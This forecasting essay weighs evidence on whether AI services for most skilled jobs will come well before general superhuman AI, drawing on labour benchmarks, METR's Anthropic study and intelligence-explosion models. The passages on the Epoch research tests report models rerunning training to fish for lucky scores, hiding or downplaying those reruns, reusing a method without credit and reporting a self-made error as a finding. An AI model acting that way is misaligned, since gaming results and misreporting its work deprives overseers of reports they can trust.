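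So far the evidence suggests that skills carry over well to harder versions of familiar work, less well to unfamiliar settings, and better when the training is varied. Companies can buy varied training, so these limits may shrink as models are trained on more kinds of work. That would allow data and engineering to spread AI services through the professions, as Ngo expected, while steadily making the underlying model more general.

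### Whether anyone can draw the line in advance

People can easily relabel an algorithmic advance as engineering after the fact. Someone could say this of reasoning models because reinforcement learning already existed. But attention, the Transformer's central mechanism, was also a few years old in 2017, when "Attention Is All You Need" showed that a network could rely on it almost entirely. If putting known parts to better use is only engineering, AI has had very few algorithmic advances.

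Measuring the size of an improvement doesn't answer the question either. At small scale the Transformer was about eight times as efficient as an LSTM, a smaller gain than Patel and Han attribute to better data. Its full importance became clear only after companies had spent enough on computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they were building large models, in which case spending helped to produce the algorithms.

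The choice of label alone can change a forecast. The rough 5% yearly chance of a decisive breakthrough came from counting reasoning systems as one of two major inventions in a decade. Counting them as engineering instead halves that chance to about 2.5%. If services need 15 years, the chance that services come first then rises from 47% to 69%.

The claim that general intelligence needs a breakthrough has the same weakness. If its supporters can call each new success engineering, and call whatever finally produces general intelligence the breakthrough, no result could count against them. To avoid this, they would have to say beforehand which methods count as existing ones. For example, they could predict that the learning methods of December 2026, with more data, computing power and problems to train on, will be enough for most skilled jobs but not for general superhuman AI. Nobody is likely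 to test this prediction at full scale, because companies change methods and data together.

Naming a specific missing ingredient is more practical because the claim can be tested. For example, someone who thinks AI must keep changing its weights as it works can predict that a model with fixed weights and good notes will never learn a job as well as a person does over a year. If such a model does learn a job that well, the prediction is wrong, even if the notes took a lot of engineering. Ngo's "algorithmic advances" and "cognition-first approach" are too broad to test in this way.

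## Does replacing a worker require near-general ability?

Ngo said in 2019 that his claim would fail if doing human jobs well took capabilities close to AGI. Nobody could test this then, because AI was nowhere near doing a skilled job. Researchers can now give models whole pieces of paid work and see which parts they get wrong.

### What a job adds to its tasks

An accountant for small firms spends much of the day on tasks that AI already does well, such as matching payments to invoices. But she also remembers that one client always forgets to mention his second van, works out what another means by "the usual treatment", and chases a colleague for the payroll figures. Occasionally she gets a case that no manual covers. If that happens once in 200 cases and her firm handles 1,000 a year, an AI that did the rest perfectly but didn't recognise these cases would produce five bad sets of accounts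 a year. Someone would have to check all 1,000 to find them, and take responsibility for any that were missed.

Some of these obstacles have little to do with intelligence. An Epoch AI essay on why AI hadn't automated its author's email gives mostly mundane reasons, such as the AI not knowing the author's schedule or what the author and a colleague had said earlier about a project. An employer could supply much of this by recording meetings and sharing calendars with the AI. Legal responsibility is another such obstacle. If the law requires a human auditor to sign the accounts, a human will sign them however good the software becomes.

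The abilities to work out what a client really wants and to notice that a case is unusual aren't specific to accountancy. If AI can't replace workers without such abilities, Ngo's condition for being wrong is at least partly met.

Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who gave the talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering something the company can stand behind. Coding agents have sped up only the second part, which he estimates is about a third of the work.

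Narayanan also distinguishes reliability from accuracy. If an AI that is right 70% of the time always gets the same 70% of tasks right, an employer can hand those tasks over, but if it might fail unpredictably on any task, a person has to check everything. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined made this distinction. Across models spanning about two years, accuracy rose steeply, but his team's measures of reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

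### The Remote Labor Index

Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI tested AI on 240 complete freelance projects (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). They bought most of the projects from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the median cost was $200. The averages were 28.9 hours and $633, or about $22 an hour.

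An AI agent gets the brief and the files and has to produce the finished work. Three people compare the result with the professional's version and decide by majority whether it meets the brief as well as that version does and whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. They report that judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but when nearly every project fails, two judges who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

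In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, earning $1,720 of a possible $143,991. Across all the agents, about 46% of the work was poor quality, 36% was incomplete and 18% included corrupted files. Some videos ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and one house looked different from one view to the next.

Scores then rose quickly. The table combines the original results with later ones from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

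| AI system | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% each |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% |

Part of the rise probably came from better test conditions. By the time the Center for AI Safety tested Fable 5, it was giving each agent up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise the work. It allowed $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. If Fable 5 had used the full $150 every time, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same budget would work out to about $360 per acceptable project.

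Fable 5's mistakes show some of what remains hard. Asked to change the stone in an engagement ring, it produced an attractive 3D model with crude prongs. Its floor plan and animated advertisement were better than earlier models' but still not good enough for a client. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a handsome picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its actual 3D model was malformed. The models also could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, though a skilled person can do either quickly. Even the weaker agents of 2025 sometimes succeeded at sound effects, logos, reports and interactive charts.

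In programming, AI does worse on tasks that take people longer, which is why METR can measure time horizons, but on the Remote Labor Index its success rate didn't fall on longer projects. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially when that means looking closely at a building or trying out a game. An AI judge built by the Center for AI Safety also had trouble checking the work. The Center calibrated it on older models, but it estimated GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, almost three times the human judges' figure.

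The index by Mazeika and colleagues excludes tutoring, project management and other work that involves talking to clients or belonging to a team, so an AI with a perfect score might still be unable to replace many freelancers, let alone salaried staff. But it also includes a lot of visual work that lawyers and financial analysts never do, so it may understate how much of their work AI could take over.

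### Other tests of professional work

OpenAI's GDPval produced much more favourable results at almost the same time. Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to write tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts compared AI and human results without knowing which was which. They rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of cases.

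The difference between 47.6% and 2.5% probably comes mostly from the kind of work tested. GDPval tasks usually end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, which language models handle much better than 3D models or films. Both tests supply clear instructions and the necessary files, so they provide little evidence about whether AI could find out for itself what a client wants.

Newer tests fall between these extremes. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries, with verifiable results. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of them. Its overall score is 77.4%, presumably because partly finished work earns credit. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticises the choice of fields in such tests and argues that testers who want to track the best models should concentrate on fields where those models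 will matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading. That may be right for this purpose, but Ngo's claim is about most skilled jobs, including the government and property work that the paper leaves out.

Epoch AI's researchers tested models on their own work, which is closer to an ordinary job. *The Epoch Brief* describes 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee. Yet Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

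In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their word limits so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. This error is more worrying than a badly drawn ring because it would have misled anyone who trusted the report. Astra could design and run the experiment, but didn't notice that its own mistake had caused the result.

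Hong and colleagues also dropped the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates this task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra still fell short of the employee standard in November, although OpenAI had promised "professional outputs that match industry standards" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Theorems before floor plans

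By the time AI could complete 41% of the freelance projects, people had used it to solve some extremely hard open problems in mathematics. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The same model failed most of the freelance projects, half of which had cost $200 or less.

One reason is that only one attempt at a proof has to succeed. An AI with a one in 200 chance of proving a theorem at each attempt will almost certainly prove it within 1,000 independent attempts, and a proof checker can identify the valid proof. A designer who delivered 999 bad logos along with one good one would soon lose clients. Mathematicians also rarely need private information about a customer's tastes, and they can write down everything relevant.

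The comparison also understates how well AI does on freelance projects relative to mathematics. People hear about the theorems that AI proves but rarely about the ones it tries and fails to prove, while the Remote Labor Index counts every failure. On a random sample of open mathematical problems, AI might well succeed less than 41% of the time.

The mathematical results show that difficulty for people is a poor guide to what AI will do first, though they don't show that drawing a floor plan is harder than solving an open problem in mathematics. Proving theorems is also only part of a mathematician's job, since somebody has to decide which ones are worth proving. In a test in political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions.

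### How general a replacement has to be

Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to automate all current remote work would probably have many of the same general cognitive skills as people. Calculators replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, but those workers could retrain for jobs that calculators couldn't do. An AI that had mastered every remote job could probably learn the new ones as well. Ngo gives a similar condition under which his claim would be wrong. But his claim requires AI to do only most cognitively difficult jobs, not all remote jobs, and some jobs need far fewer skills than others.

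The answer depends on whether the same missing ability prevents AI from replacing workers in different jobs. If AI can't replace architects because it can't inspect a 3D model, and can't replace musicians because it can't transcribe a recording, companies can solve these problems separately and automate the professions one at a time. But if AI can't replace either because it doesn't notice its own mistakes, solving that problem could make many professions automatable at about the same time, and would also bring general superhuman AI closer.

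In tests, AI agents show both weaknesses limited to some kinds of work and weaknesses common to many. Their successes on the Remote Labor Index cluster in particular kinds of work, which suggests that different kinds pose separate obstacles. But agents in research, design and architecture all judge their own results poorly, and most skilled jobs depend on that judgement. It seems likely that companies will overcome the specific obstacles first, as they collect suitable training data, and that the shared ones will delay full replacement in many professions.

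This makes a long gap less likely than it looked in 2019. Ngo imagined an AI lawyer that replaced people by imitating old cases, while knowing little else. Now, a model that becomes good enough to replace lawyers will probably already be better than nearly all mathematicians at proving theorems. The two milestones are still distinct, because replacing a worker means being as good as a competent professional in one field, while Ngo's general superhuman AI has to match the best person in nearly every field.

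In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI under a definition that covers most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. But he points out that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs. If he is right, AI could come close to general ability at computer tasks before it can replace most office workers.

### The arithmetic of a nearly automated job

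Even an AI that does most of a job can have a modest effect. Let a be the share of a worker's time that AI takes over, and suppose the AI does its part instantly. The worker then spends all day on the rest, so

largest possible increase in output per person = 1 / (1 − a)

If AI does 90% of a job, output can rise at most tenfold, and if it does 99%, at most a hundredfold. Narayanan estimates that coding is about a third of a software engineer's work, so automating all the coding would raise output to at most 1.5 times its current level.

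Checking greatly reduces these figures. The last column of the table shows the figures if a person has to check everything the AI does and checking takes 15% of the time the work used to take.

| Share of the job AI does | Largest increase in output | Largest increase with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 4.3 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 6.3 times |
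| 100% | no limit from human time | 6.7 times |

If someone has to check the AI's work, raising the share of the job it can do from 90% to 99% increases output by only about half. At that point employers gain more from an AI they don't have to check than from one that can do slightly more, so the slow improvement in reliability that Narayanan found matters a lot.

If nobody has to check the AI's work, steady progress has its largest effects at the end. Suppose AI takes over another ten percentage points of a job each year. Output per person doubles over the first five years, growing about 15% a year, which is easy to mistake for the effect of an ordinary good technology. It doubles again over the next two and a half years, and it doubles during the ninth year alone. By the end of the tenth year, the job no longer needs a person.

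The Remote Labor Index may already show a similar pattern. The success rate rose by 13 percentage points in the roughly eight months between the first results and Fable 5, then by more than 25 points in the five months to Fable 5.2. But the odds of success, the ratio of successes to failures, grew at nearly the same rate throughout:

from 0.026 to 0.188 in eight months, or 28% a month

from 0.188 to 0.704 in five months, or 30% a month

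A steady improvement in ability could therefore explain an apparent acceleration. At 30% a month, the success rate would pass 90% in about ten months. But that forecast has a weak basis, since it relies on three results from agents working under different conditions, and the last projects may be hard for reasons that more of the same progress won't remove.

Higher output per person doesn't necessarily mean fewer jobs. Narayanan points out that the number of radiologists has grown since Geoffrey Hinton predicted about a decade ago that they would almost disappear within five years, and that the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. When a service becomes cheaper, people often buy more of it. This extra demand can keep employment up while some of the work still needs a person, but not once AI can do the entire job more cheaply. Employment can therefore stay high until automation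 is almost complete. Narayanan also cites cash machines, which at first led American banks to open more branches and hire more tellers. Banks cut those jobs sharply after customers switched to banking on their phones.

### Low displacement as evidence

So far AI has displaced few workers. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), a quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers usually lay off around 1.7 million people a month. Goldman also estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than it would have if the earlier trend had continued. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) puts the unemployment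 rate at 4.0%.

The layoff count could be too high or too low. Narayanan says that in every case he and his colleagues examined, the company was under financial pressure and found AI convenient to blame. But companies can also shrink by not replacing people who leave, which layoff counts don't include, and hiring had stalled by November.

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor expect AI to displace workers slowly because they see it as a "normal technology", one that may change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, but only as fast as organisations adapt. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric power. They took about 40 years to learn to rearrange machines and rebuild factories along assembly lines, which also required new ways to train and hire workers. Narayanan expects a similar delay with AI. He agrees that AGI has arrived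 in one sense, because existing models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without getting any better.

This argument is about adoption rather than ability, but the two are harder to separate than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Narayanan lists poor reliability among the obstacles that companies will overcome gradually through use, but an AI that nobody can leave unsupervised can't replace a worker, so AI is slow to spread partly because it isn't good enough.

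The comparison with electricity also becomes weaker as AI improves, because an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around itself. An AI that could do everything a remote employee does could read the company's old emails, learn its software and ask colleagues how things work. Companies already absorb new employees this way without rebuilding their offices. Narayanan expects such "drop-in" replacements to fail, as they did with electricity, but his evidence comes from systems that still need a lot of human help. Cotra adds that people who expect AGI very soon often have a milder version of it in mind, which makes the transition afterwards look longer. Even in what she calls a slow takeoff, AI that fully automates scientific thinking transforms the world within years.

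That reply works best for remote work with few legal restrictions, especially freelance work, because clients already buy finished projects from strangers and don't have to reorganise anything to buy them from an AI. It works less well for medicine, where Narayanan notes that clinical trials can take 10 to 15 years, or for professions in which the law requires a person to sign.

Low displacement is therefore weak evidence about what the newest models can do. Suppose that if AI could already do most skilled jobs, there would still be a 60% chance of seeing figures like today's, because adoption takes time, and that if it couldn't, the chance would be 95%. Someone who started with even odds would then put the chance that AI can't do most skilled jobs at

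0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61%

The figures are more informative about older models, which employers have had time to try. If GPT-4 had been able to replace most lawyers and programmers in 2023, there would probably be clear signs of it by now. But Fable 5.2 came out only on 9 November, so November's unemployment rate contains almost no information about it. Epoch's rejected work and the 59% of freelance projects that Fable 5.2 failed are much better evidence that AI can't yet replace most skilled workers.

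## Could automated AI research reverse the order?

AI companies may only need to automate their own jobs, rather than most skilled jobs, before they build general superhuman AI. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate AI research and development, and that there is little reason yet to automate anything else except to raise or earn money. If they succeed, AI could take over AI research first and then build a system that can do the other jobs too.

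Drexler expected automated AI research to supply a growing range of services, but it might instead produce a general system before those services exist. A generally superhuman system could also do the skilled jobs, so the order can't strictly reverse. But the gap between AI being able to do most skilled jobs and becoming generally superhuman could shrink to months, and Ngo's claim requires a significant gap. AI research would still have been automated before the general system arrived, but it is only one of the many skilled jobs the claim covers.

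### Forethought's three phases

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes a sequence of this kind in three phases. The first is scaling, in which companies carry on much as they do now until AI matches people at AI research. Forethought places that point where a company would make about as much progress using only its AIs as using only its human researchers. The second is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI inside data centres, mostly through better software because the supply of chips grows more slowly. The third is broad deployment, in which AI learns thousands of particular jobs.

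A lack of data could slow every phase, and Forethought thinks it could cause a significant delay in the first. Companies are already gaining less from training on more text because good text is scarce. They have plenty of code to train on, but few records of research judgement, such as how someone chose which experiment to run. If AI skills continue to transfer poorly from one setting to another, companies may have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job.

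During an intelligence explosion, AI would face what Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Current models understand the Transformer so well because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that explain or use it. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist yet, and a few AI-written papers won't make up for it, since models need many more examples than people do. AI could therefore fall behind human researchers in understanding the new methods it invents, even if it matches them on existing ones.

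Data quality would also become harder to improve. Companies now raise it by filtering out poor text and paying experts for good examples. OpenAI, for instance, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models. These methods can make the data as good as the best people's work, but beyond that AI has to produce better examples than any it has seen, perhaps by thinking about each one for much longer. Forethought would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. It expects them to lengthen every step by a similar proportion, so steps of 12, six and three months might become 18, nine and four and a half, and progress would still accelerate.

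After the intelligence explosion, AI would still lack data on most jobs. Forethought expects a better learning method to solve this. AlphaZero's training method worked for both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. If automated researchers found a method that learned from as few examples as a person needs, 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which would give AI about 300 years of experience in each job. Employers might refuse to share their data, though they might agree if the resulting AI worked only for them. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion.

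This is the least convincing part of the argument. AlphaZero's method and the Transformer are famous partly because they worked on new problems, whereas people have forgotten many methods that didn't. Also, 1,000 auditors wearing cameras for four months won't record what happens when someone discovers one of their mistakes three years later.

In Ngo's sequence, data drives progress in the professions first, and new algorithms then lead to general intelligence. Forethought reverses this order, with AI finding the better algorithm first and then needing much less data from each profession. At the end of the explosion, AI might be far better than people at research and able to learn any trade. But it would not be generally superhuman in Ngo's sense, or able to replace most skilled workers, until it had learned most trades. It could reach both milestones within about a year.

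### The threshold for accelerating progress

Whether an explosion happens depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) models this with a fixed amount of hardware. Better software lets the same chips run more and better AI researchers, who improve the software further. But researchers usually make the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work.

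Let S be the capability of the software, R all the research effort so far, and r the number of times S doubles whenever R doubles. If AI does all the research, the amount it does each year is proportional to S:

S ∝ R^r

research per year ∝ S

Each doubling of capability then takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before. The threshold is r = 1, where every doubling takes the same time. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

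| r | 1st doubling | 4th doubling | 7th doubling | 10th doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | about 3 weeks | 2 years 2 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.75 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | about 17.5 years |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as capable. If r stayed at 1.5, capability would become infinite after 29 months, so something the model leaves out, such as the physical limits of the chips, would have to stop the growth. If r were 0.75, AI would still improve itself, but each doubling would take longer than the last.

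To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, the computing needed to run image-recognition software at a given level of performance fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. If research effort had doubled every 20 months, r would be 20/15, or about 1.3. If it had doubled every 12 months, r would be 0.8.

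Eth and Davidson conclude from evidence in several fields that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above 1. But they measure effort by the number of researchers, even though those researchers also had more computing power each year, and some of the apparent software progress came from better data. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI think the data and assumptions in this debate are shakier than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them.

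### Computing power for experiments

Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so faster researchers don't produce equally fast research. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

speed of research = (speed of researchers)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

If AI made researchers ten times as fast but the company had no more computing power, research would go only about 3.5 times as fast. In the feedback model, if researchers' speed rises in proportion to S and computing power is fixed, r must exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, instead of 1 for progress to keep accelerating. An r of 1.5 would then be too low.

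Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also make experiments cheaper. If experiments became cheaper as fast as the software improved, the threshold would go back to 1. The real threshold is probably in between, because some ideas have to be tried on large models. Training a new model can also take months, which limits how soon AI can benefit from its own improvements. Eth and Davidson think more efficient methods could shorten the training too.

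Methods that bring larger gains at larger scale, like the Transformer, are a bigger problem for a software intelligence explosion. Forethought suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast without growth in training compute, which would halve r. That would move us from the top row of the table to the bottom one, where ten doublings take about 17 years instead of two. Forethought accepts that this could very plausibly prevent the explosion.

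Even below the threshold, full automation of AI research would speed up AI progress. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson, who wrote the 2025 report with Daniel Eth, expects progress to become two to three times as fast even if it doesn't keep accelerating (Davidson, 2026). At that pace, a five-year gap between AI services for most skilled jobs and general superhuman AI would shrink to 20 to 30 months.

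### Can AI invent a new method?

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published for Epoch AI in October 2026, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could discover a new training method without help. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to beat a strong existing method, giving each model 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

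On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method. But Sol's method made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye adjusted for this and counted only legitimate improvements, the figure fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until one scored well by luck. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns at all. In a company, a person would have to check all such work, which would use up some of the time saved.

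Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had apparently seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without crediting the paper, but its version didn't match the original. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave up after several bad results. This suggests that AI has trouble both thinking of research ideas and making them work.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because SDPO is a published success, and most human researchers with the same budget wouldn't have found anything as good either. To measure how far AI is from replacing researchers, Epoch would need to know how often human researchers succeed at the same task.

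*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a less structured test. AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the main research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' authors, who graded the results, rejected both. The authors may have been biased towards their own approaches, and two papers is a tiny sample, but the results fit Epoch's. The agents were much better at building and running experiments than at working out what to learn from them.

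These are only some of the things AI researchers do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks, from monitoring training runs to maintaining computing clusters, and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. Researchers could use such a list to check whether a rising test score reflects progress across the job or only in the parts that are easy to test. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

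### METR's study of Anthropic

AI could speed up research a great deal without inventing anything important by itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far of how much AI has sped up research. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

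METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which included unreleased models. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

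METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Its guess, which it calls substantially uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, without AI the pace would have been

1 + 0.2 × 0.9 ≈ 1.2 times the old rate

instead of 1.9 times. AI would then be making progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is a little less dramatic than the headline figure.

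It is harder to say how much faster this makes the researchers. Greenblatt's formula implies that they would have to be about 2.4 times as fast to produce a 1.6-fold gain with the same computing power. That is close to Kwa's July estimate of about 2.5, which he based on people at Anthropic merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If coding had been half of their work and the rest went no faster, their output would have risen by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, though Kwa allowed for AI writing wordier or less useful code.

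Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI has sped up AI research by four to nine times, perhaps even ten. She notes that better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must have improved more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. She also thinks researchers have to work faster and faster to maintain that pace, because the easiest ideas are found first. She says a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but this depends on AI increasingly speeding up its own development.

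METR's findings fit the poor results in the invention tests. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". So the speed-up so far comes mainly from AI helping people, who still supply most of the important judgement. METR also measured progress on well-specified tasks, so a doubling on its measure might mean a smaller gain at jobs with less clearly defined goals.

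Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). That analysis matters because a shortage of computing power for experiments could decide whether the acceleration continues.

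### The sceptics' missing explosion

In September, the futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam gave a sceptical account of AI improving itself in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, describes it in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) as an argument that an intelligence explosion isn't imminent. Naam's question is reasonable, because companies already use AI throughout their research. If this were enough to start an explosion, there should be some sign of it in the rate of progress.

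Public models showed little sign of acceleration. Epoch's trend for reasoning models fitted a straight line reasonably well until the middle of 2026. Mowshowitz, who is far from sceptical, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one step up with Anthropic's Mythos and otherwise no change in pace.

METR's report, published six weeks after Naam's essay, is the best answer to this. It included models that the public hadn't seen, and those models showed faster progress. The early stages of an explosion would also be easy to miss. In the example with r at 1.5, the second doubling takes 4.8 months instead of six, a difference that ordinary variation between models could hide.

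Davidson adds that METR's findings count against the strongest version of the argument from computing power, which holds that extra researchers, human or AI, hardly help unless computing power grows faster. AI seems to have sped up progress substantially without that faster growth. Davidson still thinks computing power could become a limit later, and his view shifted much more towards an early date for fully automated AI research than towards an explosion afterwards.

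Naam could accept all of METR's figures and still doubt that an explosion is near. The figures show that progress sped up, but an explosion requires it to keep speeding up. One comparison between two periods isn't enough to distinguish a permanent doubling of the pace from the start of a runaway process.

### What this does to the two drivers

If AI can discover the new algorithms that Ngo thought general intelligence would need, his second driver depends on the first, because companies would use data and engineering to build the AI researchers that find those algorithms. General intelligence could then need a breakthrough, as Ngo thought, but arrive sooner than he expected. Dai suggested this in 2019 when he asked why nobody would use AI services to design an AGI.

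If automated research sped up progress on services and the search for the algorithm equally, it wouldn't change which is likely to come first. In the earlier calculation, services come first with probability exp(−hT), where h is the yearly chance of finding the algorithm and T is the number of years until services can do most skilled jobs. If h is 5% and T is six years, the probability is 74%. If both kinds of progress become three times as fast, h rises to 15% and T falls to two years, so the probability is still 74%.

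But the speed-up does make a long gap less likely. The chance that services arrive at least five years before the breakthrough falls from exp(−0.05 × 11), or 58%, to exp(−0.15 × 7), or 35%. And services may not speed up as much as the search for algorithms, because some of the data they need comes from work such as court cases and audits, which AI can't make finish sooner. If h triples but T falls only from six years to four, services have a 55% chance of coming first, and only a 26% chance of doing so by at least five years.

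The opposite could happen if AI remains much better at engineering than at invention. It could then help companies build practice tasks, clean up data and adapt models to one profession after another, while people still did most of the work of finding the missing algorithm. That would bring services forward more than general superhuman AI and strengthen Ngo's case for a gap. The results from Epoch and Kirgis and colleagues fit this better than an imminent explosion, but they come from tests of mid-2026 models. Better engineering also lets human researchers try more ideas, so even AI that invents nothing would probably bring the breakthrough somewhat closer.

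## What observations would decide between the views

Ngo's claim can't be tested as worded, because people could dispute what "most", "replace", "superhuman" and "significantly" mean. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* raises a similar problem with "AGI", which has no agreed test, and suggests that forecasters might do better to watch for specific abilities or effects. Testing Ngo's claim would require defining which jobs count, what counts as replacing a worker, what counts as general superhuman ability, and the minimum number of years between the two.

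### A version that could turn out false

Suppose a panel today lists 100 occupations that require long training and consist mostly of cognitive work. AI can replace workers in an occupation if, in a six-month trial, employers find its work as good as a competent professional's, check it no more closely than a colleague's, and pay no more for it than for a professional's. AI services have arrived when AI passes this trial in more than half of the occupations. General superhuman AI has arrived when one system matches or beats the best specialists on 95 of 100 cognitive tasks, which the panel picks from many fields and keeps secret until the test. Ngo's claim is true if AI services arrive at least three years before general superhuman AI.

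Suppose AI passes the employers' trial in half of the occupations in 2029 and in nine-tenths in 2031, and one system equals the best specialists in 2032. The claim would then be barely true, and changing any one of the terms would make it false.

| Change to the terms | Services arrive | General superhuman AI arrives | Gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2029 | 2032 | 3 years | true |
| Nine-tenths of the occupations instead of half | 2031 | 2032 | 1 year | false |
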